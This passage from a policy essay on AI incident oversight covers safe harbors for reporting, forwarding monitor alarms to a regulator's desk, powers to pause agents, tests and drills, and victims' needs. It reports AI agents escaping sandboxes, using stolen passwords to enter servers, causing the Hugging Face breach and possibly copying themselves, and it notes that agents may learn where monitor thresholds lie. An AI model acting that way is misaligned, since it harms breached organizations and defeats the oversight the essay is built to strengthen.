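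In return, the airline has to follow an approved plan, send the FAA summary statistics and report each correction it makes. The FAA can withdraw its approval if the airline fails to correct a danger found in the data or continues a pattern of violations. Any data the airline collects after that are no longer protected. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also prevents public disclosure of the information the agency receives.

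This is a good model for the quarterly statistics that a company might send about its minor alarms, but a poor one for urgent alerts, because only the airline sees the data from individual flights. It is also unclear how many airlines would have quit without the rule, since their threat to leave was partly a bargaining position. An FAA trial that began in 1995 found that the data provided safety information unavailable from any other source, but this doesn't show what effect the protection had.

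The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, controllers and others. NASA, which doesn't regulate them, receives the reports and removes identifying details. Section 91.25 of the FAA's regulations, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, bars the agency from using the reports for enforcement, except for information about accidents and crimes. Under a separate policy, the FAA can also waive a pilot's penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, even if the FAA learned of it some other way.

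Wei and Heim attribute the system's success to these protections, NASA's independence and the FAA's early efforts to involve the industry. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, but nobody knows how many people would have reported without the protections.

NASA's similar program for American railroads suggests that protection isn't enough. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programs also depend on labor unions, which barely exist at AI companies.

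Environmental programs provide better evidence about effects. In 1995, partly in response to cases like that of Coors, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted an audit policy that reduces fines for companies that find and report their own violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico list its original terms. The EPA would waive the part of the fine that reflected the seriousness of a violation if the company:

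- found it through a systematic audit;
- disclosed it within ten days, before the government or a plaintiff prompted it to;
- corrected it within 60 days and took steps to prevent another; and
- cooperated with the agency.

A company that found the violation some other way but met the remaining conditions got 75% off. The policy excluded repeated violations and any that had caused or might cause serious harm. The EPA could still recover the money a company had saved by breaking the law.

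In an anonymous 1999 EPA survey, more than 84% of respondents were extremely satisfied with how the agency had handled their disclosures. But *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing* points out that this small, voluntary survey was the agency's only formal evaluation of the policy, and that it did not analyze why companies had decided to police themselves. Companies are also likely to be satisfied when they have just received a large discount.

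Independent studies are more informative. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined the cases filed under the policy and found that it encouraged disclosure, but that the violations companies disclosed were mostly minor compared with those the EPA found itself. Companies may have kept quiet about serious violations, though they may also have fixed those earlier. An AI regulator that offered a discount might similarly receive many alarms about trivial breaches of limits and few about break-ins.

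Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the government had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. Immunity from prosecution also made disclosure more likely. In later work, they found that companies that disclosed voluntarily complied better afterward. The discount therefore seems to work best alongside inspections, which raise the chance of exposure.

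States offered companies different kinds of protection, and comparing them is the closest thing to a direct test of how generous a safe harbor should be. Guerrero and Innes followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003. Toxic pollution tended to fall where states kept audit findings confidential or gave limited immunity from penalties, but it rose where they gave more sweeping immunity, because companies had less reason to prevent it. States didn't choose their laws at random, so other differences between them could explain part of this.

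A duty to report can also work without immunity. Wei and Heim cite a study of state laws that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. The study found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10% on average. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by about 13% in states that required companies to report these breaches too. The study didn't measure whether companies monitored more or less.

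### What AI companies have done so far

No public evidence shows an AI company removing a monitor, lowering its sensitivity or writing vaguer findings because outsiders might see the results. No company has had to forward its alarms automatically, so the objection that forwarding would weaken monitoring is still a prediction.

The little evidence that exists suggests the opposite. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded their monitoring after disclosing their incidents in the summer of 2026. But by then they had learned how much an unnoticed incident could harm them, which means a higher H in the model, and they had chosen what to disclose and when. A company that volunteers a carefully written account may react very differently to a rule that sends out every serious alarm within minutes.

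The effect will be hard to prove later because companies have published so little about their earlier practice. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* found no information on a framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. The best evidence would be internal records that companies don't usually publish, such as a lawyer's advice about a monitor's settings.

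Commentators still expect companies to be cautious about reporting. TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity* discusses SAFE, a proposal for reporting incidents involving AI agents. A company would notify the affected organization immediately, send a confidential report within four business days and publish preliminary findings within 30 days. TinyFish objects that companies would have good reason to stay quiet, because SAFE provides neither an independent body to hold the data nor a legal safe harbor. That is a reasonable inference from aviation practice, but TinyFish gives no example of an AI company staying quiet.

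### Do safe harbors excuse negligence?

Suppose a company runs its hacking tests in an insecure sandbox because fixing the sandbox would delay a product by a month. Its agents escape several times. Each time, the company reports the escape within a day, and a safe harbor spares it the penalty. The company monitors well and reports candidly, but it has little reason to fix the sandbox.

*Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows how discounts can increase harm. In its model, fines are too low to make misconduct unprofitable, and shareholders design managers' pay to maximize profits after fines. A discount for reporting makes misconduct even more profitable. The misconduct may end sooner, but the company may do so much more of it before reporting that the total harm is larger. The company can also weaken the effect of fines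 on individual managers by giving them more shares or insuring them.

Prosecutors have moved in the direction that raises this concern. Under a policy introduced by the US attorney in Manhattan, a company that reports its own fraud and makes reasonable efforts to compensate victims can avoid prosecution, fines and forfeiture, even if senior leaders took part or the press had already exposed the fraud. A company could reasonably plan around terms like these.

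The argument applies less to accidents like the Hugging Face breach, from which OpenAI didn't profit. It applies much better to the decisions that make such accidents likely, such as restarting a test quickly or running it without the usual safeguards, because these save time and money.

Companies can also satisfy the conditions for leniency without taking more care. In *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, Laufer argues that some buy only as much compliance as they need to shift liability away from themselves, and then have less incentive to be careful. Arlen, whose work did much to justify leniency, opposes letting companies escape liability by having a compliance program, which she calls "all too easy to fake". In Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, she adds that a company that reports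 and cooperates should still pay civil penalties, because otherwise it could encourage crime, report it and keep the profits.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats a developer's liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the backstop for its other obligations.

These arguments are convincing against broad immunity but weaker against a narrow safe harbor, which could reduce the government's penalty without reducing what the company owes its victims or its duty to fix the problem. The law could also protect the alert while still allowing penalties for the event. Aviation rules do this by barring the use of flight data but letting the FAA act on other evidence.

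A safe harbor with the EPA's original conditions would have been narrow, rewarding prompt notice of smaller incidents but excusing very little of what went wrong in July. OpenAI's notice to Australia about the Medicare breach would have missed the ten-day deadline by almost three weeks, and Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police would have been close. The Hugging Face breach would probably not have qualified, because it was serious and OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of the same behavior.

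GovAI recommends piloting safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting, and a pilot seems right because so little is known. It could cover only alarms from testing and internal use, and expire after two years unless a legislature renewed it. There are too few large developers for a practical randomized trial, but a regulator could introduce the protection for one type of system before another, then check whether coverage and the results of replayed incidents improve more where it applies. Counting reports alone would be misleading, because many minor reports would look like success.

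### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | How it changes the company's decision | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required minimum monitoring | Removes the option of not monitoring | Prevents gaps in coverage | The company may install the cheapest monitor that passes |
| Safe harbor | Lowers E | Encourages clear writing and early notice | May excuse carelessness |
| Penalty for missing alarms | Raises F | Makes ignorance expensive | May produce a flood of weak alarms |
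| Outside tests of monitors | Raises r | Detects monitors that have become less sensitive | Doesn't reveal what staff leave out of their findings |

A monitoring requirement should probably come first, because it works even when disclosure is very expensive for the company. The law could require a monitor on every agent that can run code or reach a network, including agents in research and testing. Arlen and Kraakman note that courts can judge equipment such as cameras and tape recorders more easily than they can judge human diligence. Checking whether an AI monitor is running should likewise be fairly easy, but checking whether the engineer who gets its alarms takes them seriously should be much harder.

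A minimum standard for monitoring needs outside tests, because a monitor can run continuously without detecting anything. Testers could replay past incidents from many companies or plant harmless events to see whether the monitor detects them. They should not be paid by the company, since Arlen and Kraakman warn that a company can privately persuade an outside monitor to do its job badly or cover up what it finds.

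Penalizing companies for missed alarms is risky until such tests show what a competent monitor can catch. If a company pays for every missed event, including those no available monitor would have noticed, it will forward anything faintly suspicious, as banks do. The penalty should apply when the company had no working monitor or had weakened the one it had, and it should be separate from any penalty for the event itself. California's maximum penalty is too small for this, but the EU's could be large enough.

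A government could also help pay for monitoring, for example by funding monitors that any company can use. This would lower c and might matter for small developers. But the government should not pay companies for each alarm. As Arlen and Kraakman point out, a company that earns a reward for reporting misconduct might encourage misconduct to report it.

The remedies can reinforce one another. In the model, a company facing an outside cost of $25 million stopped monitoring. If a narrow safe harbor reduced that cost to $15 million and outside tests raised the chance of exposure from 30% to 50%, monitoring would be worth $2.5 million, two and a half times what it costs, with no increase in the penalty.

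## Acting on an alarm and testing the arrangement

Sending an alarm outside the company helps only if the recipient acts on it. A good desk could, within an hour, call the operator and warn anyone whose systems an agent has entered, and neither step requires special legal power. Stopping an agent against its operator's wishes is harder, because neither the United States nor the European Union clearly gives any authority a power suited to halting a company's internal test at short notice outside working hours.

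Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments should work out which actions and decisions a report is supposed to drive before they set its deadline and contents. The argument is about cyberattacks, but it also applies to AI alarms. For each type of urgent alert, the desk's staff should write down what they might do the night it arrives. If there is nothing they might do, that type of alert belongs in the daily summary.

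### The first hour, day and fortnight

Consider alert 0412 again, in which a fictional company's coding agent logged in to a forbidden server with a password it had found. Suppose the server belongs to a supplier, which makes the alert urgent. The desk could start with this timetable and revise it after a few drills:

| Time since the alert arrived | What the desk does | Legal power needed |
|---|---|---|
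| 5 minutes | Acknowledges the alert and gives it to one named analyst | None |
| 10 minutes | Checks the signature, any registered test that permits the behavior, and similar alerts from other companies | None |
| 15 minutes | Calls the operator to ask whether the agent is still running, whose server it is and who can stop it | None to ask; a power to demand answers if the operator refuses |
| 30 minutes | Requests a pause if the agent is still running and the operator has not shown that the alarm is false | None |
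| 45 minutes | Warns the supplier, or sooner if it already knows whose server it is | Permission to share confidential information |
| 1 hour | Orders a pause, or asks the regulator to, if the operator has refused | Power to stop |
| 12 hours | Reads the operator's comment and compares it with other records | Power to demand records, unless a contract provides them |
| 24 hours | Tells the regulator whether the alarm was real, false or still undecided | None |
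| Day 3 | Opens part of the sealed log if the explanation is weak, and tells the supplier what it shows about its systems | Power to demand records, or a shared key |
| Day 10 | Checks the repairs before the operator restarts the agent | Power to stop, if the operator won't wait |
| Day 14 | Closes the case, or records why it is still open and when to review it | None |

A pause request should specify what to pause, which in this case would be the run itself and any other run that can reach the same passwords. Stopping a single run would not have been enough in OpenAI's case. The operator should also freeze the agent without deleting anything, because investigators may need to run the model again. Some agents need a safe stopping point, since stopping one halfway through moving a database could leave the database unusable.

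The desk will have an easier conversation with the company if the company has already decided when to stop the agent. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to write a control policy with intended responses to defined scenarios, and to build software that enforces it automatically. A company could give the desk a copy, so that the analyst can ask why the company isn't following its own policy instead of arguing about how dangerous the agent is.

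Restarting agents deserves as much attention as stopping them. The federal practices listed in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) include verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's repairs in July closed only one way out, so the desk should ask what would stop an agent that tried another.

Two weeks is usually long enough to find out what an agent did, but perhaps not why. At least two proposals in Congress would create bodies that could investigate for longer. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Markey's proposed board, which would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November bill for a board that would cover both AI and cybersecurity.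 The desk could pass its worst cases to either board.

### Authority to know, to demand answers and to stop

A recipient that only has the right to know about alarms can call the operator and warn others, but if the operator replies that everything is under control, it has no way to check. A recipient that can also demand answers can get the logs and interview the engineer who closed the alarm. Neither level of authority lets the recipient stop an agent whose operator has decided to let it continue.

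| Authority | Know | Demand answers | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Serious incidents | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing |
| California | Critical safety incidents | Mainly through the attorney general | No specific power |
| US federal government | Mostly what companies volunteer | General laws only | Export controls |
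| Nonprofit evaluators such as METR | What companies agree to show | None | None |

The Commission has the broadest powers, but lawmakers wrote them into the AI Act for models on the market. Withdrawing a model from sale might not end a test inside the company, and the procedure is too slow for an emergency. Britain set up its AI Security Institute without statutory powers, so the institute has depended on companies' cooperation.

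The US government has already used export controls to force a company to withdraw models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls this approach a de facto licensing system and notes that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear even which models were covered. A desk could hardly base a timetable on an unpublished framework.

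*AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticizes an executive order from earlier that month for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order created much of the structure a workable system needs but failed to make it mandatory. A statute could address both complaints by specifying who can stop an AI system, for how long, and how the company can appeal.

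The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would do part of this and would also make companies report incidents (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu says the aim is to prevent "catastrophic harm". If only emergencies that extreme qualify, the department could not order a shutdown because an agent used one stolen password.

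A smaller power would be more useful for most alarms. The regulator could order a company to pause a test for up to 24 hours, and a senior official would have to approve any extension. If one in 20 urgent alerts is real and each pause costs the company $50,000, the pauses cost $1 million for every real event they interrupt. That seems reasonable if the event might become another Hugging Face breach. Pausing a product used by millions of people would cost far more, so the regulator should need stronger evidence to order it.

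China's general emergency framework has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) finds that AI companies' safety policies match the first two, and recommends that Chinese regulators make such policies mandatory. Mandatory policies would help produce warnings, but the power to stop a system belongs to the response phase.

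A stop order also works only if the company can obey it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of the copies. The same problem would arise if an agent copied itself to someone else's servers. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends comprehensive emergency protocols for when human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. In such cases, the desk would need contacts at cloud and network companies as well as at the developer.

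### Would the regulator share the blame?

A regulator that receives live alarms will eventually ignore one that mattered, and the company will point out that the regulator knew. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, mishandled warnings about Bernard Madoff's fraudulent investment business. In 2009 its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints over 16 years and never investigated them competently.

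The SEC's failure badly embarrassed the agency but didn't excuse Madoff, who received a 150-year sentence. Some of his victims sued the government, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. So an overseer can share the blame without reducing the wrongdoer's. Some blame is useful, because it gives the desk's managers a reason to make sure someone opens the alerts.

The more realistic danger is that officials will try to protect themselves by requesting a pause after every alert, or by quietly encouraging companies to send fewer. The law should therefore make clear that the operator remains responsible after it sends an alert, and that silence from the desk is not approval. The analyst should write down the reason for closing each case, so that a later reviewer can judge the decision by what the analyst knew.

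In the United States, the wording of the timetable can affect whether the government can be sued. The government is generally immune from lawsuits over its policy judgments, but the Supreme Court held in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) that this immunity doesn't apply when officials break a specific, mandatory rule. A binding duty to call within 15 minutes could therefore lead to lawsuits that a target would not. Congress might want to allow those lawsuits, but it should make that choice deliberately.

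The operator's own engineers may also relax because someone else is watching. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before it ended, 85% of those who thought they were the only listener went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

Those students had no assigned roles, whereas an on-call engineer is assigned to answer the desk within 30 minutes. Engineers could still become complacent after the desk has caught a few of their mistakes. A company could check for this by planting test events, randomly telling its engineers either that the desk has a copy of the alarm or that they are on their own, and measuring whether they respond more slowly when the desk has a copy.

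### Unannounced tests and drills

A desk that goes months without an alarm learns little about whether the arrangement works. In 2015, news organizations reported that undercover government testers had carried banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Passengers had no reason to expect such a high failure rate from the airports' ordinary statistics.

Sending the desk a fake alert would test only the desk. To test the whole chain, a tester could run a small program inside the company that copies a dummy password and uses it to log in to a decoy server. The tester would then record when the monitor detected the activity, when the alert arrived, when an analyst opened it and when somebody called. The tester should tell one senior person at the company and one at the desk beforehand, and end the test before anyone warns a real outsider or stops real work. Everyone else should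 treat each alert as genuine until the test ends, or they may dismiss a real one as a test.

A desk that passes 20 tests out of 20 could still be failing about 14% of the time, using the usual 95% confidence level. Showing a failure rate below 5% would take 59 passes in a row, or almost five years of monthly full tests, so testers should also replay hundreds of recorded incidents through the monitors. Replays are easy to run, but they don't test whether anyone answers the telephone.

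People who work for neither the company nor the desk should choose the replayed incidents and keep some secret. Otherwise engineers may tune a monitor to pass the test without improving it much. The federal guidance recommends partnering with independent outside auditors, so some companies may already have suitable people.

Drills are better for practicing decisions. In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs tabletop exercises about AI failures. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool that officials are using to decide whether a politically explosive video is fake. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) warns that few organizations are prepared for such failures. SANS, which trains cybersecurity staff, asks organizations whether they have rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week.

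An alarm desk should rehearse handling two alarms in the same night. In one, the operator could refuse to pause because a test is nearly finished. In the other, the affected organization could be a small firm that doesn't answer its phone until morning. The drill should include the lawyers who would have to approve a warning, since they are often left off the on-call list.

### Four measures of performance

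The desk could publish four figures each year:

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known incidents alerted | Serious incidents for which the desk got an alert before hearing another way, divided by all known serious incidents | Incidents that nobody noticed are missing |
| Delay | Time from the start of the behavior to the alert's arrival, and from then to the desk's first call | An average can hide one very long delay |
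| Precision | Alerts that turned out to be real, divided by all alerts with a verdict | A higher threshold improves it even if the desk misses more |
| Share leading to action | Alerts followed by a pause, warning, repair or investigation, divided by all alerts | The desk can count trivial steps as action |

The share of known incidents that the desk was alerted to is the most important measure and the easiest to misread. In an invented example, ten companies have 24 known serious incidents in one year, and the desk receives alerts about 15 of them. The share is 15 ÷ 24, or 63%, which seems respectable.

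But most of the 24 are known only because of the alerts. A fairer test uses the incidents that victims, journalists and later reviews of old records found without the desk's help:

| Invented data | Desk received an alert | Desk received no alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others found it independently | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Nobody else found it | 12 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 15 | Unknown | Unknown |

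The desk had alerts for three of the 12 incidents that others found, or 25%. If the alerts caught 25% of all incidents, the 15 alerts imply a total of about 60, including 36 that nobody has discovered. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish they catch and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

With only 12 incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. The estimate also assumes that the two ways of finding incidents are independent. If conspicuous break-ins are easy for both monitors and victims to notice, even 60 is too low. If the desk's warnings reach victims before they can discover anything themselves, 60 is too high. Still, reporting only the 63% would greatly overstate how well the desk is doing.

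### Warning signs

Some problems show up before the annual figures do. Each has innocent explanations, so the desk should investigate before accusing anyone:

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | More worrying cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts fall suddenly | The company fixed a common fault or ran fewer tests | Someone weakened or disconnected a monitor | The number of monitored systems, changes to settings, replayed incidents |
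| Many alarms fall just below the threshold | Minor events are more common than serious ones | Someone adjusted the scores, or agents learned where the line is | Blind scoring of the same logs by an outsider |
| Nobody opens some alerts | They duplicate other alerts | The desk is overloaded, or staff have stopped trusting that category | How long alerts wait, by category and shift |
| Victims or the press report an incident first | The victim noticed unusually quickly | The monitor missed it, or the company held back what it knew | Old logs, and when the company's staff first discussed it |

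The desk should compare the number of alarms just below the threshold with the number just above it, rather than only count those below. The number should fall gradually as scores rise. If the threshold is a score of 0.90, 40 alarms between 0.85 and 0.90 and 30 between 0.90 and 0.95 would be unremarkable, but 40 and four would be suspicious. To make this comparison, the desk needs the scores of the alarms below the threshold, perhaps sent with the quarterly statistics.

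A report from a victim is the most serious sign, because by then every earlier safeguard has failed. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) says that Hugging Face alerted the FBI to the July attack. The FBI then knew about the attack but not who was responsible. An alarm desk should arrange for the police to pass on such reports quickly, so that it can compare them with its alerts and ask AI companies to search their logs.

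### What affected organizations need

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued in early December that the federal guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance covers affected parties, but it is voluntary, so they can't insist on any of it. The United States has no law giving victims such rights in most of these incidents, which weakens the defense that those rights belong in a law rather than in guidance.

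An organization that an agent has broken into needs different information than a regulator does. It needs to know which of its systems the agent entered and when, which passwords the agent used, what it copied and whether it has stopped. The organization has little use for the model's name or the purpose of the test, so the AI company can usually give a useful warning without revealing much about its research.

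The warning should also be blunt. In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries issued advice on communicating during outages. SecureWorld's *CISA, Partners Issue Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Crisis Comms* contrasts that advice with vague status pages that leave customers guessing whether they are under attack. An AI company could begin with "Our agent entered your server at 02:11 and we have stopped it", then say what it doesn't yet know and when it will call again.

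Affected organizations may have urgent legal duties of their own. SANS asks whether they have planned for a break-in caused by a supplier's internal test, including whom to call, what to request and what they owe their customers. Healey cites a federal count of 22 US agencies that require reports of cyber incidents, only three of which accept another agency's form, and mentions that India requires notice within six hours. An organization could therefore have to report a break-in within hours of discovering it, while the AI company whose agent caused it has weeks to report, or no duty to report at all.

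The AI company whose agent caused the breach should help with this work. It could provide a signed record of the agent's actions, which the victim could give to regulators, customers and insurers. It could also offer technical help, at least by giving the victim's security staff access to a model that will analyze files from the attack. Safeguards against hacking might make a defender's AI provider refuse to handle such files, and SANS asks defenders what they would do if that happened.

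The desk should notify affected organizations before it closes a case and let them challenge its findings, since they may have records that contradict the company's. They may prefer to stay anonymous, so the desk should not publish their names without a good reason. If they want compensation, they will need the sealed logs, so the company should have to keep them until any claim is over.
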